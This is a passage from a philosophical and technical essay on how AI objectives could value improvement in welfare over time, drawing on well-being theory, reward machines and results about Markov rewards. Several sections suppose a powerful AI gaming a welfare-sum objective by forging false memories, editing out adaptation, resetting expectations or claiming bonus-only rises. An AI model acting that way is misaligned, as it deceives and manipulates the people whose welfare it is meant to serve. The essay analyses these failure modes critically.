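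A cleaner test uses a rise that affects nothing else. Suppose that everyone's background mood brightens from 3 to 7, so slowly that nobody notices, while in the other future it stays at 5. The people in both do, learn and hope for exactly the same things. This case is coherent, and the rise does not seem to be worth much. Feldman argues that if people notice the slope of their lives and enjoy it, their enjoyment is part of the sum, and if they do not notice, the slope can hardly have made their lives better. (This overlooks people who notice and care about the direction of their lives, but whose total pleasure is the same.)

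The test supports Hersch and Weltman on the value of slope alone. But a rise might be valuable only when people bring it about themselves, or when it makes sense of earlier struggles, as in Velleman's example of the marriage. The unnoticed change of mood has neither feature, so the test leaves both possibilities open. The test also doesn't support a future in which nothing changes, because that future would have no learning or achievement. To defend it, someone would have to argue that feeling as if one had learned and achieved things is as good as doing so.

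## The reply that good moments already include progress

Years of learning the violin still affect someone's present moments, through their memories, their skill and their pleasure at finally playing well. A defender of momentary objectives can therefore agree that progress matters but deny that a sum over moments leaves it out. On this reply, if we describe each moment fully enough, its score will already reflect how the person got there.

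### Memory as part of the present

A reader objected to Yudkowsky's 4D valuations because memories are physically part of the present state. The reader could not think of a present state with such memories that was worth less than the whole history leading up to it.

The reply works for ordinary lives. Suppose each moment's score is its level of welfare, plus one point if the person remembers being worse off in the previous period. The uphill life of 2, 4, 6 and 8 then scores 2, 5, 7 and 9, for a total of 23, while the downhill life stays at 20. The rule scores each moment separately and still ranks the uphill life higher.

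However, the moments' scores add up to 23 in any order. If we move the last moment of the uphill life to the front, memories included, it still scores 9, although the remembered events have not happened yet. The rule therefore gives credit for the memory of a rise, not for the rise itself. In ordinary lives, that memory is good evidence that the rise happened.

A strong optimiser could produce memories of progress that never happened. An AI able to build minds could create one at level 8 that falsely remembers being at 6, and keep that memory fresh. Four periods of this score 9 each, or 36 in total, against 23 for the real ascent. The real ascent scores lower because of its early periods, which the AI can leave out while still supplying the memories.

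Forgery would be harder if the objective also required other kinds of evidence, such as old letters, worn tools and friends who remember the same events. But these also exist in the present, and an AI with enough control over matter could make them all.

An extreme version of the reply is harder to dismiss. If the laws of physics allow only one past for each complete state of the universe, a rule could in principle work out the real past from the present state and score that. Forgery would fail, because the forger's own work would leave traces. But such a rule would use the present only as a source of information about the past, and nobody could calculate it. (Engineers can instead add a record of the past to the state, producing an augmented state.)

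### Feelings that respond to change

Another version of the reply is that people get used to good fortune. If life became good and then stayed the same, it might soon stop feeling good, so an AI that maximised momentary happiness would have to keep improving things.

The best-known evidence comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They gave 26 people in a brain scanner 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, their money grew from £20 to £28.51, but their happiness went from 60 to 54, a change that was not statistically significant.

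The following equation predicted the ratings better than a range of alternatives:

Happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ γ^(t−j) CRj + w2 Σ γ^(t−j) EVj + w3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPEj

Each sum covers every trial j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it, and EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if they chose that instead. RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's actual payoff minus its average payoff. The weights w and the forgetting factor γ, which makes older events count for less, differ from person to person. With γ at its average of 0.61, a pound won five trials ago has 8 per cent of the effect of a pound just won.

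The model explained 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. It implies that winning nothing makes people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. Their earnings rose on average, but their happiness did not. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one preregistered repeat of the study, which mostly confirmed its results.

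Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, which is different from whether they are going better than before. A person who expects a pay rise every year, and gets it, earns more than before but has no pleasant surprise. The experiment also measured reactions to small sums of money during a game, which may be a poor guide to how people feel over decades.

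Even if each moment's happiness depends on recent events, the total may hardly depend on their order. Suppose a win adds 10 points to happiness at once. With γ at 0.61, its fading effect adds up to about 26 points if many trials follow, but only 10 if the win comes on the last trial. Shuffling the gambles together with their outcomes therefore changes happiness at individual moments a lot, but the total only a little. The total is slightly higher when good luck comes early, because there is more time to enjoy it.

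Momentary happiness may depend more on learning than on winning money. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* compared models of happiness in a task where the odds were either stable or volatile. One model predicted happiness from how likely a win seemed and how far the outcome differed from that estimate. It explained 58 per cent of the variation when the odds were stable and 62 per cent when they were volatile, against 47 and 51 per cent for a similar model that used reward prediction errors. This would support the reply, since a mind in an unchanging world eventually has nothing left to learn. But a model based on wins and losses did about as well, at 57 and 63 per cent, so the comparison does not clearly separate the pleasure of learning from the pleasure of winning.

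In Rutledge's task, the gambles set the expectations. In life, expectations adapt to experience, so order matters. Suppose people expect 0 at the start and then always expect the level of the previous period, and their happiness is the difference between what they get and what they expect. The uphill life feels like 2, 2, 2 and 2, totalling 8. The downhill life feels like 8, −2, −2 and −2, totalling 2. But a flat life at 8 feels like 8, 0, 0 and 0, which also totals 8. This kind of adaptation counts against a decline, but gives a gradual rise no advantage over an immediate jump to the same level.

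### Editing out adaptation

An AI that could alter minds could also remove adaptation from the people in the flat life. They would then feel 8, 8, 8 and 8, and the total would rise from 8 to 32. Their bliss would no longer fade, so there would be no need to improve on it.

Simulations by Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, help to show what such an AI would be removing. Dubey and colleagues wanted to know why creatures would habituate and compare at all, when both tend to make them unhappy. They simulated agents that searched a grid for food and learned from the following reward:

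f = w1 × r + w2 × (r − Q) + w3 × (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, which is 1 at the food and 0 on an empty square. Q is how much the agent currently expects from the action it took, so the second term produces habituation. The third term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that led agents to collect the most food.

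Dissatisfaction improved the agents' performance. On a small grid with the food in a fixed place, agents that learned only from comparison collected an average of 2,097 units over a lifetime of 2,500 steps, while agents that learned only from the task reward collected 1,322. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives −0.95 on every empty square, so it avoids squares it has already tried and finds the food sooner. The advantage was larger when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents that combined expectation with comparison gave up on the old location more quickly, so they averaged 2,846 units over 5,000 steps, compared with 840 for agents that used only the task reward.

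Dubey and colleagues treat f as a very simple measure of an agent's happiness. The agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level (ρ) of −0.1 receives 0.1 on every empty square and will probably never find the food. They call such an agent deluded, but an AI that maximised f would want to make more like it. With w3 at 1, the other weights at 0 and ρ at −100, an agent would score 100 at every step without finding anything. The AI might still need something like dissatisfaction in the machines that searched for better technology, but it would not need it in the minds whose happiness it was adding up.

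A summary of Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) warns that deleting the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to improvements, comes close to tampering with boredom. It raises the alternative of improving people's lives faster than they can adapt, if the universe contains enough fun for that. But an AI that cared only about the sum of happiness would have no reason to choose this harder alternative.

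A defender could count only minds that adapt as humans normally do. This would block the crude edit, but expectations, like memories, are part of the present state. So an AI could create a mind that expected little, give it something wonderful, and reset its expectations before the mind got used to it. Every moment would then be a delightful surprise, even though the mind adapted normally.

### A broader account of the moment

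So far, the reply has relied on a person's mental states. In *A new well-being atomism* (2022), Hersch and Weltman, who deny that slope matters in itself, offer a broader version in which the welfare of a moment has three parts. The discrete part is what the person enjoys at the time. The retrospective part depends on how the present looks in light of the past, and the expectational part depends on what the person expects, or could expect, of the future.

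The main example is Val, an actor who struggles in obscurity from 1980 until winning an Academy Award in 2005. The award is worth more to Val because of the struggle, but the extra value belongs to 2005 and the years after, when Val can look back. The earlier years remain as bad as they were. The award has this extra value even if Val never thinks about the past, as long as Val is able to.

This gives the defender of sums a direct answer to Velleman. If success after a hard childhood is worth more than the same success after an easy one, the uphill life has a larger total than the downhill life. On this view, it was a mistake to think that we could change the slope and keep the sum fixed. Hersch and Weltman accept one side of Brown's dilemma and give up the claim that the two lives have equal sums.

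Whether this is still a theory about moments depends, in Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, on "momentary well-being internalism", the thesis that nothing that happens at other times affects someone's welfare now. Hersch and Weltman say their view satisfies this thesis, because what counts is whether a comparison is possible now. Their analogy is judging that a painting is better than one seen yesterday. The judgement is made now, and anything else that made the comparison possible would serve just as well.

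This seems to allow false memories to count, since a detailed false memory of yesterday's painting would also make a comparison possible. Elsewhere, however, Hersch and Weltman say that the retrospective part depends on "the present fact that one's past contains certain features". No AI can create that fact by editing a brain. But if welfare depends on that fact, two minds that are physically identical today can differ in welfare because of what happened years ago, which internalism was supposed to exclude. Calling it a present fact does not help much, because we can restate any fact about the past in that way, such as the present fact that Rome once had emperors.

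The expectational part has a similar weakness. On Hersch and Weltman's view, an athlete's training is good for the athlete if it can be expected to lead to victory, even if bad luck prevents it. They compare this to pricing an investment by its expected return. This is a sensible way to treat luck, but a powerful AI could control the evidence on which people base their expectations. Someone who seemed to remember forty years of improvement would have good reason to expect another. An AI could restore that apparent memory and expectation every day without ever delivering the improvement.

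### Welfare that depends on other times

Some philosophers openly reject internalism and hold that other times can affect the welfare of a moment. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, contrasts them with Velleman, who keeps the welfare of each moment fixed. Dorsey thinks that winning the Heisman Trophy, a prize for college football players, did less for O. J. Simpson's welfare at the time because a very public downfall followed. Antti Kauppinen similarly holds that painful training benefits an athlete who later wins the championship and harms one who loses.

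Campbell (2014), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, argues that this fits the way people ordinarily talk. When Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest in 1953, the size of their achievement depended on nobody having done it before. A law student who will never qualify may be wasting years of effort, while another student doing the same work is laying the foundations of a career. Campbell thinks we can reasonably say that the first student is already worse off.

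Campbell applies the same idea to the shape of a life, meaning how the levels of ordinary goods such as happiness and knowledge change over time, before any value for shape is added. If a lifelong decline in these levels is bad, Campbell suggests that it is bad at every moment, including the happy childhood, though it matters much less then than the happiness itself. We might add 1 to each period of the uphill life, giving 3, 5, 7 and 9, and subtract 1 from each period of the downhill life, giving 7, 5, 3 and 1. The totals are now 24 and 16.

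The shape of overall welfare, which counts everything good or bad for a person, raises a harder problem. Campbell imagines someone who thinks it is beneficial to have exactly the same curve of overall welfare as Charlie Chaplin. If Chaplin's curve already includes this benefit, he has the curve partly because he benefits from having it. If the curve leaves the benefit out, adding it changes the curve, and Chaplin no longer has the original curve. Campbell concludes that the shape of overall welfare probably cannot be good or bad for anyone.

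An objective that rewarded rising welfare could also give ambiguous scores. Suppose a rule adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 points to four successive periods if overall welfare rises throughout. If a life's ordinary goods stay at 5 in every period, its scores could consistently be 5, 5, 5 and 5, because overall welfare does not rise without the bonus. They could also be 5, 6, 7 and 8, because overall welfare does rise once the bonus is included. An AI looking for the highest score would choose the second set and claim a rise that consisted entirely of bonuses. Basing the bonus on whether ordinary goods rise avoids this problem.

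If welfare depends on the real past, false memories add nothing to it, and editing out adaptation does not create an improvement over time. But a moment's score then no longer depends on that moment alone. Instead of u(s4), the fourth moment's score is something like u(s4; s1, s2, s3), and on Dorsey's view later states matter too. The objective may still be a sum, but this no longer restricts it, because any valuation V of a whole history can be written as a sum over moments by giving the last moment a score of V and every other moment a score of 0.

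### A mind created today

Suppose two minds are physically identical this morning, both at welfare level 8. One has lived four decades, at levels 2, 4, 6 and 8. An AI assembled the other overnight, with memories of the same four decades. Both expected today to be a little worse than it is. The table shows today's score under each rule, if the rule adds one point when its condition holds.

| Condition for the extra point | Mind that lived the ascent | Mind created overnight |
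|---|---|---|
| It remembers being worse off | 9 | 9 |
| Today is better than it expected | 9 | 9 |
| It has some basis for comparing today with a worse past | 9 | 9 |
| It really was worse off in the past | 9 | 8 |

The third row covers the reading of Hersch and Weltman on which anything that allows the comparison is enough. The last row covers the other reading of their view, and accounts on which a moment's welfare depends directly on the past.

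Someone who thinks that welfare depends only on what happens in a mind will say that the created mind lacks nothing. They could add that remembering a decade at level 2 is better than living through one, so the false memories spare someone real suffering. But the created mind is wrong about what it has done with its life. It may be proud of having patiently rescued a marriage that never existed.

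Requiring a real past does not guarantee that an AI would choose a real ascent. If each real improvement adds one point, the four decades of ascent score 23. A mind created at level 8 and kept there for four decades scores 32 without any extra points. The ascent scores higher only if each of its three improvements adds more than 4 points.

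## Writing the value of change into an objective

Engineers could give an AI a reason to prefer real improvement in welfare by rewarding it directly. The reward would then depend on the past, so the AI would need a record of it. Rewarding each rise in welfare requires only the previous level. A rule against falling below past peaks requires the highest level so far, and a reward for redeeming earlier hardship requires a record of what happened and what came of it.

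### Gains and losses

Some philosophers, including Joshua Glasgow, treat gains in welfare as good in themselves and losses as bad in themselves. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, quotes Glasgow's example of two possible years in a person's life. In one, the person starts out lonely and unemployed and ends up in love and happily employed. In the other, the order is reversed. Glasgow finds the improving year preferable, even though the changes in love and work are due to luck and everything else is equal.

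A reward that reflects this view can compare each welfare level with the one before:

r(t) = w(t) + a × max(0, w(t) − w(t−1)) − b × max(0, w(t−1) − w(t))

Here w(t) is momentary welfare in period t, before any bonus, and max(0, x) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set how much gains and losses matter. The first period has no predecessor, so its reward is just w(1).

If a and b are both 1, the uphill life of 2, 4, 6 and 8 scores 26 and the downhill life scores 14. But a life of 2, 8, 2 and 8 also scores 26. With equal weights, the bonuses and penalties always add up to the last level minus the first, so the route between them makes no difference. Someone who thinks that setbacks make a life worse needs b to be larger than a. With b at 2, the uphill life still scores 26, but the alternating one drops to 20. (With a larger than b, an optimiser could profit from repeated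 falls and recoveries.)

### Past peaks

Glasgow's principle, as Kauppinen quotes it, is that "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be". This could mean more than the formula captures. If someone falls from 8 to 4 and stays there, the formula penalises the fall once, but the person is still worse off than they used to be in every later period. To count this, the objective needs a running maximum, M:

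r(t) = w(t) − c × max(0, M(t−1) − w(t))

M(t) = max(M(t−1), w(t))

M(t) is the highest welfare level up to period t, and c is the penalty for each point that welfare falls below the previous peak. The table compares the rules with a and c both set to 1. Every life has a plain sum of 20.

| Life | Gains and losses count equally | Losses count double | Penalty for being below a past peak |
|---|---|---|---|
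| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2, 8, 2, 8 | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| 8, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

The peak rule gives the uphill life and the flat one the same score, because neither ever falls below an earlier level. The rule discourages losses but doesn't reward gains, so anyone who also values the rise would have to add a bonus for it.

For a civilisation, engineers would also have to decide whose peak welfare counts. The highest average welfare so far is a single number, but it would hide one person's decline if other people's gains made up for it. Detecting that decline would require a separate record of each person's peak.

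### Hardship that later success redeems

Neither formula can distinguish Velleman's two marriages, in which the same welfare levels come in the same order. *Well-Being and Time* gives other cases of this kind, such as a politician whose years of toil might end in either an electoral victory or a lottery win and early retirement. Even if both endings improve the politician's welfare equally, the toil turns out to be a good investment only if it ends in the victory.

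Velleman also thinks that a misfortune someone learns from is "not just offset but redeemed". If the value of a life were just a sum, someone urged to learn from a personal tragedy could reply that they would rather read a book, since an equally valuable lesson from any source would make up for the loss equally well.

This extra value can't simply be the usefulness of the hardship, added to the value of what it leads to. Velleman points out that if usefulness counted separately, people would have reason to pursue every goal by the most roundabout route. An objective that gave a bonus for each useful hardship would have the same flaw. One remedy would be to penalise hardship unless something good comes of it. An AI would then gain nothing by creating hardship in order to make good use of it.

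Any such rule needs a labelled history, meaning a record of which events were hardships, which goals people were pursuing, and whether the hardships contributed to later success. Kauppinen proposes a formula that uses this information:

narrative value of an event = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which the person deserves success

In this sense, someone deserves success by using their abilities to achieve it. They may adopt the goal only later. Suppose a happy marriage is worth 10 as a goal and the couple's efforts make them half deserving of it. If ten years of counselling and painful arguments contribute 0.6 to their eventual happiness, those years have a narrative value of 0.6 × 10 × 0.5, or 3. If the marriage ends and the efforts contribute nothing to later happiness, the value is 0.

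Kauppinen and Velleman disagree about whether later success changes how good the earlier years were at the time. Programmers can leave this question open if the objective is undiscounted, because the total is the same whichever period gets the credit. A more serious obstacle is that Kauppinen has no algorithm for assigning the three numbers and offers the formula only as a guide to comparing options. The formula shows what an AI would have to record, but programmers could not use it as it stands.

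### What Markov rewards cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether a designer can convey every task to a learning agent with a Markov reward. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They proved that, for each definition, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

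One of their counterexamples has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. A policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent moves back and forth between the states whatever it does. The designer must choose four rewards: L1 and L2 for the two actions on the left, and R1 and R2 for the two on the right. Both acceptable policies should get the highest score, say 10 per round trip, so L1 + R2 = 10 and L2 + R1 = 10. The four rewards then total 20, so the scores of the two unacceptable policies, L1 + R1 and L2 + R2, also total 20. At least one of these policies must score 10 or more, so the rewards don't rule it out.

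The difficulty arises because the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. A preference for improvement is similar, because a welfare level of 6 is an improvement if the previous level was 4 but not if it was 8.

The designer can solve this problem by augmenting the state with the agent's last action. The reward can then be 1 whenever the agent switches actions and 0 whenever it repeats one. The best policy is to alternate, which means taking different actions on the left and on the right. The same method works for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. The designer can add the agent's first move to the state, since its position alone isn't enough to tell which way it has been moving.

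Some rewards for change need no extra memory. Abel and colleagues allow a Markov reward to depend on the state before an action, the action and the state after it. A reward for one-step gains in welfare fits this definition if each state determines a welfare level, so a Markov reward is not always a momentary objective. The peak rule, however, needs an augmented state because the peak may lie many steps back.

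Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable Markov reward if there is one and reports failure if there isn't. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets were impossible to express, so the problem is not confined to contrived examples. However, random sets of policies may not resemble the goals that people actually have. (A later summary, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, says that every finite environment has a task of this kind. This is too strong, since in an environment with a single state a reward can pick out any set of actions.)

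Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward can still make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. Engineers could therefore reward an AI for following the best such policy for producing a rising future, but they would have to work out that policy first. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They find that Markov rewards often cannot do this.

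### Reward machines

A reward machine is a compact way to give an objective the memory it needs. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states with a starting state, a rule for moving between states and a rule for the reward to give in each. A separate labelling function lists the relevant events at each step in the environment, and these events move the machine between states.

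In their main example, an agent in an office building has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward. Reaching the office is worth 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, so the reward is not Markov when the state is just the agent's position. Adding the machine state to the position makes the reward Markov, so standard learning methods can handle it.

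A small machine could also distinguish between Velleman's marriages. It would move from "no troubles" to "troubled" after the bad years. A divorce would then move it to "wasted", with a penalty of 5, and a reconciliation would move it to "redeemed", with no penalty. Happiness in a second marriage would still count in full as momentary welfare, but it would not cancel the penalty. The machine is simple because the difficult task belongs to the labelling function, which would have to detect whether the couple's early efforts led to their later happiness or they were just lucky.

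A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. Counting bad years from 0 to 10, for example, takes 11 states. A reward machine can track the highest welfare reached so far if welfare takes only whole-number levels from 0 to 10, but not if welfare can keep rising forever. An objective for a future of unlimited improvement would need a different kind of memory, such as a variable that can hold any number.

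Ordinary reward machines also give a definite reward at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to random rewards, which could be useful if an AI had only noisy measurements of people's welfare.

### Which axiom a preference for improvement breaks

Reward machines show that some history-dependent objectives are possible. The theorem by Bowling and colleagues identifies exactly which preferences don't need the extra memory. It concerns preferences between prospects, meaning histories or gambles over them, and has five axioms:

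1. Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: combining two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
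5. Temporal indifference: placing the same step before two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

An agent that satisfies the first four acts as if it gave each history h a number, u(h), and maximised the expected value of u. Someone who values improvement can satisfy all four, since u can be any function of the whole history.

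These axioms also guarantee a reward of some kind. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step t after history h as the amount it adds to the value of the history:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Suppose a couple spend ten years at a welfare level of 3 and then become happy, at 7. If their happiness redeems the bad years, adding 1 for each bad year, the first happy year earns a reward of 17. In general, though, calculating such a reward requires a complete record of the past, which perhaps no real agent could keep. The fifth axiom allows the agent to do without that record. The five axioms all hold if and only if a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences.

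The earlier example of an extra step showed that a preference for improvement can break the fifth axiom when there is no discounting. Bowling and colleagues show that if the factor can be any number from 0 upwards, the axiom requires only that placing the same step before two prospects never reverses their ranking. The peak rule violates this weaker condition too. With c at 1, the history 1, 10 scores 11 and the history 5, 5 scores 10. If both start with an extra period at 7, then 7, 1, 10 scores 12 and 7, 5, 5 scores 13, because the early peak greatly increases the penalty for the drop to 1. Including the peak in the state solves the problem, because the two versions of each history no longer start from the same state.

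Extra memory does not help if a preference breaks one of the first four axioms. Suppose the objective is to maximise expected total welfare, provided that welfare is not expected to fall. History X has a total of 30 but falls by 4, Y has a total of 20 and stays level, and Z has a total of 10 and rises by 6. Y ranks above X because welfare falls in X. But an equal gamble between X and Z has an expected rise of 1, so it is allowed, and its expected total is 20. An equal gamble between Y and Z has an expected total of 15, so it ranks lower. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that constraints on expected rewards can break this axiom. A numerical penalty for decline would not break it.

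Skalse and Abate reach the related conclusion that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It could give welfare and improvement a weight each, for example, but it could not generally rank policies by whichever of the two they served worse. They also discuss "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could do and not only on what it does, such as always being able to return to the starting state. Wanting a civilisation always to be able to improve, whether or not it does, is a preference of this kind. Markov rewards usually cannot express modal tasks either.

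History can matter even if nobody values improvement. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day itself and loses half its value with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Playing for one day and then working for ever scores 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working and 1.00 for always playing. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it repeats this calculation each morning, it never works and gets the lowest of the three scores.

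The agent can solve this by remembering how much discounting has already reduced each objective, which takes only one extra number per objective. On the second day, play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned. Pitis proves that a Markov combination of objectives with different discount rates cannot in general satisfy the rational-choice axioms while also keeping to its plans and being indifferent between options that score equally on every objective. An AI serving several generations with different attitudes to the future could therefore need some memory of the past, even if each generation's own goal were a discounted sum over moments.

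### The cost of learning from history

An AI may not be able to learn to pursue an objective even if we can write it down. Abel and Ho distinguish the preferences that a goal expresses from the form in which an agent represents the goal. Markov rewards have the advantage of allowing dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Reward machines keep this advantage and also allow goals that refer to the past.

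The more of the past an objective depends on, the more states the AI has to track. With 11 possible welfare levels, recording the past peak multiplies the number of states by at most 11. Recording whether each of 20 hardships has been redeemed multiplies it by about a million. Recording the full history quickly becomes impossible, because with 10 possible observations and 2 possible actions at each step, there are about 10 trillion possible histories after 10 steps.

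Knowing the structure of the reward makes learning easier. Toro Icarte and colleagues let the agent see the reward machine, so that it can use a single experience to learn what the same action would have earned in other machine states. In their experiments, this and similar methods helped agents learn from less experience. If the machine is unknown, an agent may be able to discover it. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) describes an algorithm that reconstructs a history-dependent reward through experiments, with guarantees under mild assumptions. (Inferring the rule from human judgments is a separate problem.)

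*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which rewards and observations can depend on the entire past. The agent keeps a short summary of its history and updates it at every step. To maximise reward, it learns what to include in the summary and how to act at the same time. For example, a chatbot might learn to record a user's intentions without storing the whole conversation.

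Their method comes with a guarantee that training approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help. With other quantities fixed, the main term in the error bound is proportional to

H^3.5 / √K

where H is the number of steps in an episode and K is the number of training episodes. If episodes become twice as long, keeping this term the same takes 128 times as many of them. This is a limit on what Kar and colleagues can guarantee, and actual training may need far fewer. But the guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best policy, which matters if the aim is a future that improves over centuries.

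The method did better than two alternatives, which learned summaries that were good for predicting future observations, on five test problems, including navigation, machine repair and medical treatment. History matters in these problems mainly because the agent cannot see everything relevant about the present, such as how worn a machine is. In one of the navigation problems, for example, the reward is simply 1 for reaching the goal. The results show that agents can learn useful summaries of the past, but the problems don't test whether an agent can learn to value improvement itself.

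### Choosing the right function

An objective that an AI can represent and learn may still value the wrong thing. The formulas need weights for gains, losses and time spent below past peaks, and the mathematics doesn't determine what these weights should be. The formulas also assume that some increase in momentary welfare would always compensate for a decline. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, someone may think that no amount of pleasure is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the redemption of a hard life. No choice of weights can represent this view, because it rejects completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared.

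Philosophers also disagree about what the formulas should reward. Kauppinen shares Glasgow's preference for the uphill year but thinks we have it only because we assume that the person wanted love and work all along. On that assumption, the uphill year is a story of success and the downhill year a story of failure. Kauppinen denies that the order of welfare levels matters in itself, and supports this with an example from Dorsey. Two people spend their lives in machines that give them equally pleasant illusions, one of a rising life and the other of a declining one. Kauppinen finds neither life better, but an objective based on gains and losses would give the rising illusion a higher score.

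A case suggested by Elizabeth Harman is harder for Kauppinen. One gay man goes from being excluded to being accepted, and another goes from being accepted to being excluded, though neither does anything to bring the change about. Kauppinen agrees that the first life seems preferable. An objective that rewarded gains would rank it higher, but one that rewarded only the results of a person's own efforts would not. Kauppinen tentatively replies that people who identify with a group share in its successes and failures. If so, the objective would need a record of what people's communities had struggled for and achieved, as well as a labelled history of each person's own efforts.

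## Whether maximising a sum over moments leads to a standstill or a loop

According to premise 3 of the argument about boredom, the highest-scoring future eventually repeats its best moment or its best short sequence of moments. Yudkowsky argued for this informally, and mathematicians have proved versions of it for worlds with a finite number of states and for worlds described by continuous quantities, such as the size of a fish stock. Each proof assumes conditions that a real future might not meet.

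### Why some best plan ends in a loop

Suppose an agent acts forever in a world with finitely many states and maximises its average reward per step. Taking a given action in a given state always earns the same reward and leads to the same next state.

In any such world, at least one optimal plan consists of a run-up followed by a simple cycle that the agent repeats for ever. A simple cycle returns to its starting state without passing through any other state twice. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025) call the resulting path "lasso-shaped" in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. The cycle may contain only one state, in which case the agent stands still.

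This is true because an agent in a world with n states must return to a state it has already visited within n steps. The first time it does, the stretch between the two visits is a simple cycle. Removing that stretch and joining the ends leaves a shorter path, which can be broken down in the same way. Any long path therefore consists of simple cycles plus fewer than n leftover steps. The leftover steps matter less as the path gets longer, so the path's average reward approaches a weighted average of its cycles' averages, which cannot exceed the highest of them. No path can therefore have a higher long-run average than the best simple cycle within reach, and the agent can match that average by going to the cycle and staying on it.

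In *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, Tranos and Proutiere (2021) use the same decomposition to prove that any optimal cycle that crosses itself contains a simple cycle that is just as good. Suppose a six-step cycle consists of a two-step cycle averaging 8 and a four-step cycle averaging 5. The whole averages 6, so the agent would do better to repeat only the two-step cycle.

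A fuller example is a world with three parts. The first is a resting state worth 7. The second is a loop of two states worth 10 and 6, which the agent can enter only at the 10 and leave only from the 6. The third is a ladder of nine states worth 1 to 9, which the agent can enter and leave only at the bottom. From the top, it always drops back to 1. The loop has the highest average, at 8, compared with 7 for resting and 5 for the ladder. The best cycle that crosses between parts (10, 6, 7) averages about 7.67.

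If the agent can instead stay at the top of the ladder, each step there is worth 9, so the best plan is to climb once and stay.

| Plan | Total over 20 steps | Total over 100 steps | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest at 7 | 140 | 700 | 7 |
| Alternate between 10 and 6 | 160 | 800 | 8 |
| Climb from 1 to 9, drop and climb again | 93 | 496 | 5 |
| Climb from 1 to 9 and stay | 144 | 864 | 9 |

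The climb yields 36 fewer points than being at the top from the start, so it isn't worth making if only 20 steps remain, though it easily is over 100 steps. Someone who values improvement gets a real rise, but it lasts for only nine steps of an endless future.

The theorem guarantees only that *some* optimal plan has this shape. In the original version of the example, an agent could leave the two-state loop to climb the ladder after 10 steps, again after 100, again after 1,000 and so on. These detours become so rare that the long-run average is still 8, yet the agent's history never settles into a fixed pattern. An agent maximising that average has no reason to make the detours or to avoid them, but one maximising a plain sum over any finite period would avoid them, because each detour lowers the total.

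The time needed to find the best cycle depends on the method. Asadi and colleagues cite Karp's 1978 algorithm, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of possible moves. With 1,000 states and 10,000 moves, it takes roughly ten million operations. Another standard method, Howard's policy iteration, repeatedly improves the agent's choice in every state at once. Zhong and Ye (2026) prove in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that the number of rounds this method needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. An AI that planned this way and acted on each plan as it found it might change its behaviour many times before settling on a final plan.

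### Turnpike theorems

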